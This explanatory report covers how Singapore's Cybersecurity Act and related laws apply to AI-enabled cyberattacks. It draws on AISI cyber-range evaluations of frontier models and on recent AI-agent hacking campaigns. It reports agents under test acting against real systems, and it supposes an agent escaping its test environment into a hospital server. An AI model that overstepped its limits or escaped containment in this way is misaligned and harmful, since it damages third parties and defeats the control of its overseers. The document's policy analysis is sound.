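# AI-enabled cyber risk under national cybersecurity law: what Singapore and similar regimes require of AI developers and operators

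## How AI has changed cyberattacks, and what cybersecurity law regulates

AI-enabled cyber risk is the risk that an AI system helps someone break into computers, or breaks into them itself when nobody meant it to. It became urgent for governments in 2026, when frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, became able to find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 puts duties on the organisations that own the systems behind essential services such as electricity, water and health care. Parliament did not write it for developers, the organisations that train AI models, which leaves open whether a developer whose model makes an attack possible owes any legal duty, or whether only the victim does.

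### Flaws, exploits and the race to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as read private files. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. A patch is the software maker's fix. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before the maker has a patch ready, so called because the maker has had no days to fix it.

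Makers usually disclose a flaw and release its patch together. Owners learn what they need to install, but attackers read the same announcement and try to exploit the flaw before owners patch it. Owners tend to be slow. A hospital, for example, cannot switch off a ward's systems whenever an update arrives, and it will want to test the update first. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to a study by the credit-rating firm Moody's, reported in Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026). Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, summarised in Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026), found that exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in, at 31% of breaches, and that patching had slowed since the year before.

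System owners who were slow to fix flaws used to have some protection, because writing a working exploit took scarce skill and a lot of time. Frontier models have removed much of that protection. An intruder has to find a weakness, turn it into an exploit, and then move from the first machine to the ones that hold something worth taking. Each stage used to require a skilled person to work by trial and error, and a model can now do much of that work. It can also continue from one stage to the next as an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions through software tools with little human supervision. New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC New Zealand, warns in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that attackers will be able to use newly found flaws at greater speed and scale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat*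 (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient at getting it.

A campaign at the end of August 2026 shows how fast attacks can now move. According to Ezra and Zhang's *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (2026), a newsletter article from an investment firm, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management product common in schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days. Starting from an empty workspace, they compromised the first real victim in under four hours, and the next morning they compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise, a security firm that tracks attacks across the internet, counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. An owner who patched at the median speed in the Moody's study would have installed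 the fix nearly three months too late.

Sometimes attackers do not need the announcement. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a programmer whose own agents found a flaw before the public patch existed, working from a rough idea of what it concerned. Seven weeks after the print-server campaign, two critical flaws in PHP, a language behind much of the web, leaked early. Ezra and Zhang report that exploit attempts reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before a fix was available. A legal duty to patch promptly is of limited use to an owner when there is no patch to install yet.

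### The evidence from April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to a consortium of technology companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing, as InfoQ reported in *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Anthropic said it withheld the model from the public because it was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers*.

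The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, which gives regulators more to act on than the developer's description of its own product. Some of its tests were short puzzles in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

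The result that drew the most attention came from a cyber range, a simulated network that specialists build for practising attacks. AISI's range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. Its attempts reached step 22 on average, compared with step 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

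AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. AISI's staff had built the weaknesses into the range, which had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. Such a test measures whether a model can carry out a long plan, but gives no direct evidence of whether it would go unnoticed in a hospital with a competent security team. Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, modelled on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the test did not really measure its ability to attack the industrial part.

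### What newer models can do

In May, about a month after those results, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview that surpassed them. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

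By December the April range was no longer a serious test. AISI had spent five months building a harder one, "Zero Energy", with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, which for GPT-6.2 Astra was 12 out of 12. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives that model's median run as 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest as 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time.

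This test also has limits, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists those AISI acknowledged. Zero Energy had automated defences but no people responding to them. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial internal access than AISI intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a defended network than about getting into one. However, AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because solving a range every time does not show the limit of a model's abilities.

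Tests on real products also show improvement, though it is less dramatic. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest class, which is labelled "elite".

AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public would not get the same performance. OpenAI reports that in a set of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still let through about one in twelve.

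Safeguards matter even less for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can remove the protections, and the developer can never recall the copies. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheap to run. A full run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which got further. The agents in the August print-server campaign ran on a cheap open-weight model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in November, performs about as well on three new ranges as Anthropic's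 Claude Mythos 5, from June. Restricting a dangerous model therefore seems to give defenders some extra months.

### What attackers have done so far

Real-world attacks have lagged behind the tests. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July attackers had exploited just 1% of the vulnerabilities that AI had discovered. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck thought AI was, for the moment, helping the people who look for flaws more than the people who exploit them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In the same article, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Defenders have more to lose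 than attackers when an agent breaks something by mistake, since a hospital, for example, could lose a ward's systems.

At the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. By late November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers were finding the same unpatched servers and poor passwords as before, but faster and at lower cost.

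AI agents mostly succeed by exploiting neglected security, so owners' existing legal duties to patch systems and control access are still useful, though owners have less time to act. The exception is zero-day attacks, which exploit previously unknown flaws. Against these, owners can do the least and the model's developer can perhaps do the most.

### Three kinds of law, and one hospital

Suppose a criminal abroad uses an AI agent to break into a Singapore hospital's server and copy patient records. The agent runs on a model from a developer in a third country. Three bodies of law could apply, each to a different party.

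Cybersecurity law places duties on organisations that could be attacked, such as hospitals. Under Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity can designate a computer system as critical information infrastructure (CII) because an essential service depends on it. The organisation responsible for the system then becomes a CII owner and must assess its risks, meet mandatory security standards and notify the authorities of certain incidents. Health care is one of Singapore's 11 critical sectors, but designation applies to particular systems, so a hospital's patient-records system might be CII while the server that takes canteen orders is not. The owner's duties are the same whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent, and they do not apply to criminals or AI developers.

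Computer crime law targets the attacker. Singapore's Computer Misuse Act 1993 makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer without authority. It covers offenders abroad when the computer is in Singapore, but catching them depends on the police of another country. The Act also assumes that the offender is a person, so an AI agent cannot commit the offence. Someone who directs an agent to break into a hospital's computers does commit it, just as if they had typed the commands themselves.

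Frontier AI law, the newest of the three, regulates developers. Leading examples are the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. These laws require developers of the most capable models to address severe risks, in some cases before release, and to report certain serious incidents. Each law defines where it applies, and a Singapore regulator cannot enforce them. The hospital might never learn what the developer reported, or to whom.

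The same breach could happen without a criminal if the developer was testing its own agent and the agent left the test environment and entered the hospital's systems. During 2026, agents under test at several organisations acted against real systems or people, including in AISI's own evaluations, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges. The hospital's duties would stay the same. Computer crime law would be hard to apply, because nobody may have knowingly sought access to the hospital's server. The case would then depend mostly on frontier AI law, the least developed of the three bodies of law.

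### Who regulates what in Singapore

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) oversees national cybersecurity, and its chief executive, David Koh, is also the Commissioner who holds the Cybersecurity Act's powers. CSA is part of the Prime Minister's Office, but the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) manages it, according to CSA's *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026). The same document cites Mythos as evidence that AI can speed up exploit development, and records that the Commissioner wrote to all owners of critical information infrastructure (CII) about frontier AI in May 2026.

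MDDI sets the government's digital policy, including its policy on AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a statutory board under MDDI, regulates telecommunications and media and publishes voluntary frameworks for the responsible use of AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, sets its own technology-risk rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms. A bank that owns a CII system therefore answers to both CSA and MAS for a break-in, while the police would investigate whoever was behind it.

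## Working out whom Singapore's law covers

An organisation owes most of the duties in the Cybersecurity Act only after the Commissioner of Cybersecurity has notified it in writing, so it does not have to judge for itself whether its systems are critical to the country. It needs to know whether it has received a notice, whether it is likely to receive one, and whether it sells either of the two security services that need a licence. Singapore Statutes Online's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (2018) contains the tests for who is covered, as Parliament amended them in 2024, and none of them depends on whether the organisation makes or uses AI.

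### Systems that an essential service depends on

The Act's First Schedule lists 46 essential services in 11 sectors: energy, info-communications, water, health care, banking and finance, security and emergency services, aviation, land transport, maritime, government and media. The entries are fairly narrow. Health care, for example, covers only acute hospital care and disease surveillance and response, so a chain of dental clinics falls outside it. The list includes broadband access but not cloud computing, data centres or AI services. The minister can add a service by an order in the Gazette, the government's official journal, without a new Act (section 47).

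Under section 7(1), the Commissioner may designate a computer or computer system if it is necessary for the continuous delivery of a listed service, its loss or compromise would have "a debilitating effect" on the service's availability in Singapore, and at least part of it is in Singapore. Since the amendment, the Act has called such a system provider-owned critical information infrastructure. A designation lasts five years, and the Commissioner can extend it. The owner has 30 days to appeal to the minister but normally has to comply in the meantime (section 35B).

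Outsiders cannot look up which systems are CII. Notices need not appear in the Gazette, and the list of CII and their owners is secret for national security reasons, according to CSA's *Cybersecurity Act*, an explanatory page from about 2018. An AI company that sells to a Singapore power supplier may therefore not know that its product runs on CII unless the customer says so.

An organisation will often hear from the Commissioner before any designation. Under section 8, the Commissioner can require anyone who appears to control a possibly critical system to explain what the system does, whom it serves and how it is designed. If the Commissioner then sends a designation notice to an owner who cannot operate or change the system, the owner can ask for the notice to be sent to whoever can (section 7(4) and (5)).

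### Virtual machines and computers abroad

Many organisations now run their systems on virtual computers, which are simulated machines on hardware that usually belongs to a cloud company. The Act has covered these too since 31 October 2025. The owner of a virtual computer is whoever has exclusive control of it, so a bank that manages its own virtual computers owns them under the Act, even though it owns none of the hardware. *Amendments to Cybersecurity Act 2018 to update provisions*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, likewise concludes that the CII owner is responsible for cybersecurity and the supplier of the physical infrastructure is not. A virtual computer counts as partly in Singapore if any of the hardware that simulates it is there.

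The amendment also added section 7(1A), which allows the Commissioner to designate a computer wholly outside Singapore if its owner is in Singapore. For example, the Commissioner could still designate a Singapore bank's payment servers if the bank moved them to Malaysia.

A Singapore bank might escape coverage by renting virtual machines abroad. Section 2(3) extends the word "computer" to virtual computers, but expressly not in section 7(1A). If the bank's virtual machines run entirely on hardware abroad, they are not in Singapore under section 7(1), and on a plain reading they are not "computers" under section 7(1A). The Commissioner could perhaps treat the cloud company's physical servers as the critical system and use the separate rules for systems that belong to someone else, but the Act does not settle whether this is allowed.

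### Critical systems that belong to someone else

Under section 16A, the Commissioner can designate an essential-service provider that depends on a system it does not own. As in section 7, the system must be necessary to the service, and its loss must be debilitating. The provider must be in Singapore, but the system can be anywhere.

The duties fall on the provider. The system's owner has no direct duties to the Commissioner, so the provider must obtain a legally binding commitment from the owner on matters such as security standards, audits and incident notification. If the provider fails to obtain one, the Commissioner can order it to stop using the system.

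Suppose Singapore's airport came to rely on a foreign developer's AI system to route baggage, an essential service on the list. The Commissioner could designate the airport operator, which would then have to ask the developer for the commitment. The developer could refuse without breaking Singapore law, but it might lose the customer. That may not matter much to a large developer with few such customers in Singapore.

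The boundary between these two kinds of CII is not entirely clear. "Provider-owned" implies that the system's owner also provides the essential service, but section 7(1) does not require this. Read literally, it would let the Commissioner designate a technology supplier's own servers in Singapore, which would place the duties on the supplier. The supplier would have a good argument against designation, because Part 3A, which contains section 16A, would have little purpose if the Commissioner normally designated suppliers' systems under section 7(1).

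### Systems of temporary concern

Section 17 lets the Commissioner designate a system for a limited period if satisfied that it faces a high risk of attack during that period, and that its loss or compromise would seriously harm Singapore's national security, defence, foreign relations, economy, public health, public safety or public order. At least part of the system must be in Singapore. It need not support any service on the list, so a vaccination booking system could qualify during a pandemic. The designation lasts up to a year, and the Commissioner can extend it by up to a year at a time, with no stated limit on the number of extensions.

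This category could cover an AI developer. A server in Singapore that held the parameters of a frontier model would seem to meet the test if the Commissioner thought that thieves were likely to try to steal them and that the theft would endanger national security. The developer would then have to protect the server and report incidents affecting it. The developer would not have to limit what customers did with the model, because the designation is about the security of the server.

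### Powers over anyone involved in an incident

Part 4 of the Act applies when there is a cybersecurity threat or incident, and it covers people and organisations that have never been designated. An incident is an unauthorised act or activity, on or through a computer, that jeopardises the security of that computer or another one, whether or not anyone intended it. An AI agent that leaves its test environment and enters a hospital's server therefore causes an incident under this Act, even if no person has committed an offence under the Computer Misuse Act.

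Once the Commissioner has information about an incident, officers can require "any person" to answer questions and hand over records (section 19). If the incident is serious, for instance because it could disrupt an essential service, they can also order anyone to take remedial measures or stop certain activities (section 20). The section 20 order must relate to a computer that the incident may have affected. That clearly covers an order to clean up an infected server, but probably not an order to an AI developer to cut off the attacker's account, unless the developer's own computers were also affected.

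Section 23 is wider. The minister can direct any person or organisation to take whatever measures are necessary to prevent, detect or counter a threat to computers, if there is a serious and imminent threat to an essential service or to Singapore's security, economy or public safety. The measures can include providing information about the design of a computer program. A direction to block an account or explain how a model works seems to fit that wording. But it would be an emergency order about one threat and could not serve as a standing rule for developers.

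It is unclear whether any of this binds a company abroad. Section 3 sets out the territorial reach of each designation category but not of Part 4. Courts generally presume that a statute applies only within its own country unless its wording says otherwise, so a foreign developer could argue that Part 4 does not bind it. Even if that argument failed, Singapore would struggle to enforce a penalty against a company with no staff or assets there.

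### Selling security services

A firm needs a licence under section 24 if it is in the business of providing penetration testing or managed security operations centre monitoring to others, even if the Commissioner has never written to it. Penetration testing means looking for vulnerabilities in a system and breaking through its defences to test them. Managed security operations centre monitoring means scanning the information in someone else's system for signs of a threat. A firm also needs a licence to advertise these services. A company does not need one to test the systems of a related company in the same group.

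An unlicensed seller risks prosecution and also cannot sue a customer who refuses to pay (section 31), which may be the more immediate worry for a small firm. The Act contains no rule on whether a firm abroad needs a licence to test systems in Singapore. But the ban applies to any "person", and a remote test on a Singapore customer's computers has its effect in Singapore, so a foreign seller would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

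### What has not yet started

Parliament passed the amendment in May 2024, but only parts of it are known to be in force. Singapore eGazette's *Cybersecurity (Amendment) Act 2024 (Commencement) Notification 2025* (2025) brought many of its sections into operation on 31 October 2025, including those on virtual computers, third-party-owned systems and systems of temporary concern. It left out two new parts of the Act, as the law firm note Hogan Lovells' *Provisions in Singapore's Cybersecurity Amendment Act came into force* confirms:

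- Part 3C is for "entities of special cybersecurity interest", broadly organisations that hold sensitive information or perform functions important to the country. It would apply only to entities incorporated or established under Singapore legislation.
- Part 3D is for major providers of "foundational digital infrastructure" services, meaning services that support the availability, speed or security of other digital services. It would apply to providers anywhere that serve people in Singapore, and to providers that operate from Singapore.

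The amended Act is confusing to read as a result. At the end of May 2026, the text on Singapore Statutes Online defined both categories by reference to designations under sections 18(1) and 18G(1), but neither provision was there. The Third Schedule, which should list the foundational services, was also missing, as were sections 37A and 37C, which other sections refer to for civil penalties. A lawyer who read only the definitions might conclude that a cloud company could already be designated under Part 3D.

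Part 3D had probably not taken effect by the autumn. In July 2026 the government published plans for new data centre legislation that included changes to the 2024 amendment itself, which would make most sense if some of the amendment had yet to take effect. A new commencement notice could appear in the Gazette at any time, so a cloud company should check there first.

### The Digital Infrastructure Bill

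Parliament passed that new legislation, the Digital Infrastructure Bill, on 7 October 2026. It creates two kinds of licence, both under IMDA, and reports do not always distinguish them. CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* (2026), for example, correctly reports that the law requires data centres of at least 3 megawatts to hold a licence, but this licence is mainly about energy efficiency. The megawatts measure the electrical power a centre can supply to its computing equipment.

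MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) sets out higher thresholds for the security licence. The licence covers data centres of at least 10 megawatts that rent outside customers space for their own machines or supply them with cloud services. It also covers cloud companies whose revenue from users in Singapore averaged at least S$100 million a year over the previous three years. That figure includes revenue from infrastructure (computing power that customers rent) and platforms (on which customers build their own applications), but not from finished software used over the internet.

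About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 or so data centres cross the thresholds, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). The government named no companies, but Lee notes that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are large enough. Licensees will have to protect their services against physical and cyber threats, plan for recovery from disruption, and report certain incidents to IMDA.

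A data centre that a company uses solely for its own internal purposes does not need the security licence, whatever its size. An AI developer could therefore train frontier models in a 50-megawatt centre in Singapore and need only the energy licence, even though the model parameters stored there might be among the most valuable things in the country to steal. If the developer also sold access to the models from the same building, it would be serving outside customers, and whether it needed the security licence would depend on whether model access counts as the kind of cloud service that requires one.

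The Bill overlaps with the pending Part 3D because both target major cloud and data centre companies. MDDI says the Cybersecurity Act deals with cyber risk, while the Bill adds protection against failures such as fires, power cuts and faulty cooling. In October 2023, a cooling failure at a data centre caused 2.5 million failed payments and cash-machine transactions at Singapore banks. The Bill also aligns the two laws' definitions. In its *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), MDDI promises to streamline the requirements for companies that fall under both, including by letting them file a single report to IMDA for similar incidents.

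MDDI gave no start date when it introduced the Bill, and Lee reported in October that the detailed rules were still being worked out. Once the law takes effect, existing providers will have six months to apply for a licence, and those that apply in time can keep operating until IMDA decides on their applications. Unlike an owner of CII, a company that crosses a threshold must then apply without waiting for a notice. Until Part 3D or the new law starts, a large cloud company that owns no designated system has only IMDA's voluntary guidelines on cloud and data centre security to follow.

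### Penalties

The maximum penalties under the Cybersecurity Act are small for a large company, though several include prison.

| Who | Provision | Maximum penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of provider-owned CII | Section 7 | S$100,000, two years in prison, or both | Yes |
| Essential-service provider that relies on third-party-owned CII | Section 16A | The same | Yes |
| Owner of a system of temporary concern | Section 17 | The same | Yes |
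| Anyone who obstructs the investigation of an incident | Section 19 | S$5,000, six months, or both | Yes |
| The same, for a serious incident | Section 20 | S$25,000, two years, or both | Yes |
| Anyone who ignores an emergency direction | Section 23 | S$50,000, ten years, or both | Yes |
| Unlicensed seller of penetration testing or monitoring | Section 24 | S$50,000, two years, or both | Yes |
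| Major cloud or data centre company | Digital Infrastructure Bill | S$1 million or 10% of annual Singapore turnover, whichever is higher | No start date given at passage |

The figures in the first three rows are for the more serious breaches, such as ignoring a direction or failing to report an incident. Some of these offences also carry a fine of up to S$5,000 for each day they continue after conviction. Directors and managers can be guilty alongside their company if they ought to have known about the offence and did not take reasonable steps to stop it (section 36). The Act also binds the Government, but prosecutors cannot charge it.

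The figures for the Digital Infrastructure Bill come from its draft, which Lee (2026) reported on in July in *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m*. A cloud company with S$100 million of turnover in Singapore could face a penalty of S$10 million, a hundred times the basic maximum fine for a bank that fails to protect a critical system.

### Four organisations

#### A firm that sells AI-run penetration testing

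A Singapore firm that sells penetration tests performed entirely by AI agents needs a licence. The law defines the service by what the customer pays for and has no exception for work done by software. The firm is the "person" who provides the service, and the agents are its tools.

The answer may change if the firm sells its product in a different form. Under section 2(2), a company does not provide a cybersecurity service merely by selling security programs that users install, without the company's help, to protect their own computers. A downloadable testing agent could fall within that exception. The exception probably does not apply if the customer only types in a web address and the agents attack from the firm's own servers, because the customer has installed nothing.

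It is also unclear how much an agent has to do before its work counts as penetration testing. The main definition requires both searching for vulnerabilities and "compromising" the system's defences. But the examples that follow include identifying vulnerabilities and recommending fixes, which an AI scanner can do without breaking into anything. A cautious firm would get the licence. It would then have to record the name of the person who provided each service on its behalf (section 29), and the Act does not specify whose name to enter when no employee carried out the test. Naming the employee who supervised the agents seems safest.

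#### A cloud provider that hosts models

A cloud company does not become a CII owner by hosting AI models or even a bank's critical system. If the bank controls its own virtual machines, the bank is their owner. The cloud company would have duties under the Act only if the Commissioner designated one of the company's own systems, for example a server under section 17.

When the pending laws take effect, the provider will need a security licence if it meets the revenue threshold or runs a large enough data centre. The Commissioner may also be able to designate it under Part 3D. Neither law appears to distinguish between a provider that hosts a frontier model capable of attacking networks and one that hosts shopping websites.

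Access to a model can be difficult to classify. A company that rents out the chips on which customers run open-weight models is selling infrastructure, and a chatbot is finished software. Access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers build a model into their own products, has features of a platform, but a provider could plausibly argue that it is or is not one. The government has said it will explain how to calculate revenue before licensing begins, but respondents to its consultation had already asked how to attribute revenue to users in Singapore.

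#### A foreign lab that sells model access to Singapore customers

The Act currently places no standing duties on a United States developer that sells API access to Singapore companies but keeps all its servers and staff abroad. Section 7(1) applies only if the computer is at least partly in Singapore, section 7(1A) only if the owner is in Singapore, and section 17 only if the system is at least partly in Singapore. Part 3C is not in force, and would not apply to a foreign company if it were. The developer also does not need a licence to sell a general-purpose model, because a cybersecurity service is one "intended primarily for or aimed at" protecting someone else's computers. A model sold specifically to security teams for testing their systems would be a closer case.

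That leaves the powers in Part 4, which may not extend abroad, and pressure through customers under section 16A. The new licence could eventually apply to a lab with enough Singapore revenue if model access counts as a platform service, and Part 3D could apply if access counts as a foundational service. Opening a Singapore office would make it easier for the Commissioner to serve the lab with a notice, but would not by itself bring the lab into any category now in force.

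#### A bank that runs an AI agent on a designated system

The law clearly covers the bank, which was a CII owner before it installed the agent and remains one whichever developer made the underlying model. The bank must include the agent when it assesses the system's risks, and it is as responsible for an attack through the agent as for any other.

If the agent sends each request to a model on a developer's servers abroad, those servers are a supplier's computers connected to CII, and the bank may have to report certain incidents that affect them. If payments came to depend on the agent, the Commissioner could also designate the bank under section 16A for the developer's servers. That test is demanding because the loss of the servers would have to be debilitating, which it would hardly be if staff could take over when the agent failed. The designation would also be awkward to write, because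 it has to identify a computer or computer system and a developer may move a model between data centres from one hour to the next. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own designated machines avoids this difficulty, since the model is then a program on a system the bank already has to protect.

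## Assessing the risk of AI-enabled attack as an owner of critical systems in Singapore

The owner of a designated system must assess the risks to it every year, bring in an approved auditor every two years, and follow a code of practice that CSA revised in July 2026. To assess the risk of attack, the owner has to estimate how likely one is and whether the system's defences would hold, and frontier models have changed both answers. CSA's guidance on frontier AI is not binding, but an owner who ignores it will find it harder to defend an out-of-date assessment.

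### The yearly risk assessment

Section 15 of the Cybersecurity Act, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Cybersecurity audits and risk assessments of provider-owned critical information infrastructure*, requires the owner to assess the system's cybersecurity risks at least once a year. The owner can do the assessment itself and must send the Commissioner the report within 30 days of finishing.

The Government Gazette's *Cybersecurity (Critical Information Infrastructure) Regulations 2018* require the owner's assessment to identify every cybersecurity risk to the system "as far as is reasonably practicable", evaluate each risk's likelihood and possible consequences, and decide what to do about it. The assessment report must also explain the method. A new owner has six months from designation to complete the first assessment, unless the Commissioner allows longer.

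The regulations define a risk as the chance that a threat or incident will exploit a weakness in the system's security. This covers exploitation by a person or an AI agent, so owners had to consider AI-enabled attacks even before CSA issued guidance on them. The words "reasonably practicable" give owners some discretion. In 2018 an owner could reasonably have left out an attacker who writes a new exploit within hours, but that would be hard to justify now that the Commissioner has written to every owner about frontier AI.

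If the Commissioner finds an assessment unsatisfactory, the owner may have to evaluate the system's security further. The Commissioner can also appoint a security firm to redo the assessment at the owner's expense. An owner who skips the yearly assessment without a reasonable excuse, or ignores a direction to improve it, faces a fine of up to S$100,000 and up to two years in prison under the Act. The maximum penalty for failing to submit the report on time is a S$25,000 fine and 12 months in prison.

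A year is a long time between assessments if the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February. At that rate, it grows nearly sixfold in a year. The Commissioner can order an extra assessment after a "material change" to the design, configuration, security or operation of the system. This power probably does not apply when a developer releases a stronger model, because the release changes the threat but not the system. The Commissioner would instead have to rely on the general power to give owners written directions (section 12).

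The Act still requires only one check a year, but David Koh, the Commissioner, said in June that finding and fixing weaknesses should be "continuous, rather than point-in-time checks", according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore.

### The audit every two years

The audit is more independent than the risk assessment because the Commissioner must approve or appoint the auditor. The auditor checks whether the system complies with the Act, the code of practice and any other applicable standards. The owner must also send the Commissioner the audit report within 30 days, and the Commissioner can make the auditor redo any part that was not done properly.

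CSA's *Cybersecurity Audit for CII*, a page of answers for owners, tells auditors to test whether the owner's controls meet the legal requirements. They should also identify the threats the system faces and judge whether the controls are suitable for them. The second check can catch a defence that complies with the code but no longer works, as an old patching schedule might.

The Commissioner can waive parts of the code for a particular owner, but the auditor still examines the waived clauses. For example, if a hospital has a waiver for an old scanner that cannot run modern security software, the auditor should find out why the waiver was needed and check that the hospital's alternative measures work.

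### What the July 2026 code changed

The Cybersecurity Code of Practice contains the detailed rules for CII owners. Section 35A of the Act, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Codes of practice and standards of performance*, provides that a code has "no legislative effect" but that owners must comply with it. In practice the code is binding, although the section sets no penalty for a breach. The Commissioner can respond to a breach by ordering an audit at the owner's expense, sending officers to inspect the system, or directing the owner in writing to comply. Ignoring such a direction is an offence.

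CSA issued the revised code on 29 July 2026. *Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure to be Updated* (CSA, 2026) attributes the revision to attackers who use AI and to "advanced persistent threats", meaning well-resourced intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time. None of the key changes it lists is specific to AI. They mostly require better management and wider monitoring, which would help against either kind of attacker.

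#### The whole board

Under the previous code, an owner needed at least one board member who knew about cybersecurity risk. *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats* (Lee, 2026) reports that the whole board is now accountable. CSA justified the change by saying that AI had made attacks faster and more numerous, and that cybersecurity was a business risk as well as a technical one.

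The board has to keep a written cyber resilience framework and review it at least once a year. Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's CSA issues updated Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new codes, describes its four parts:

- **Tolerance:** a statement of how much cyber risk the organisation is willing to take.
- **Mitigation:** oversight of the security budget and how managers spend it.
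- **Transfer:** oversight of arrangements such as cyber insurance.
- **Recovery:** a strategy that defines the longest interruption the organisation can tolerate.

Directors also need training every year and a briefing on current threats every six months. The briefing must cover what the threats mean for the organisation and whether it should change its controls or budget. Senior managers must report to the board promptly after any material change in the organisation's "cyber risk profile". That phrase is wider than the Act's "material change" to the system, and the release of a model that can attack the organisation's network could well count. The code partly makes up for the long gap between yearly assessments, although the managers' reports go to the board and not to the Commissioner.

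#### Systems connected to CII

The old code's mandatory rules covered only designated systems. Intruders often enter through a less protected system, such as an office network, and move from there to a designated one. The new code therefore extends some rules to "interconnected systems", which are undesignated systems that the owner controls and that connect to the CII.

The owner must keep an inventory of these systems, remove unnecessary accounts and privileges, and require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for privileged accounts. It must also divide the network into segments with firewalls between them, so that an intruder in one cannot move freely to the next. It must apply security patches "in a timely manner" and, where immediate patching is not feasible, use another control in the meantime. According to Stephenson Harwood, the code doesn't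 specify a number of days for patching these systems. The owner must therefore decide what is timely, which depends on how fast attackers are.

#### The state-built detection tool

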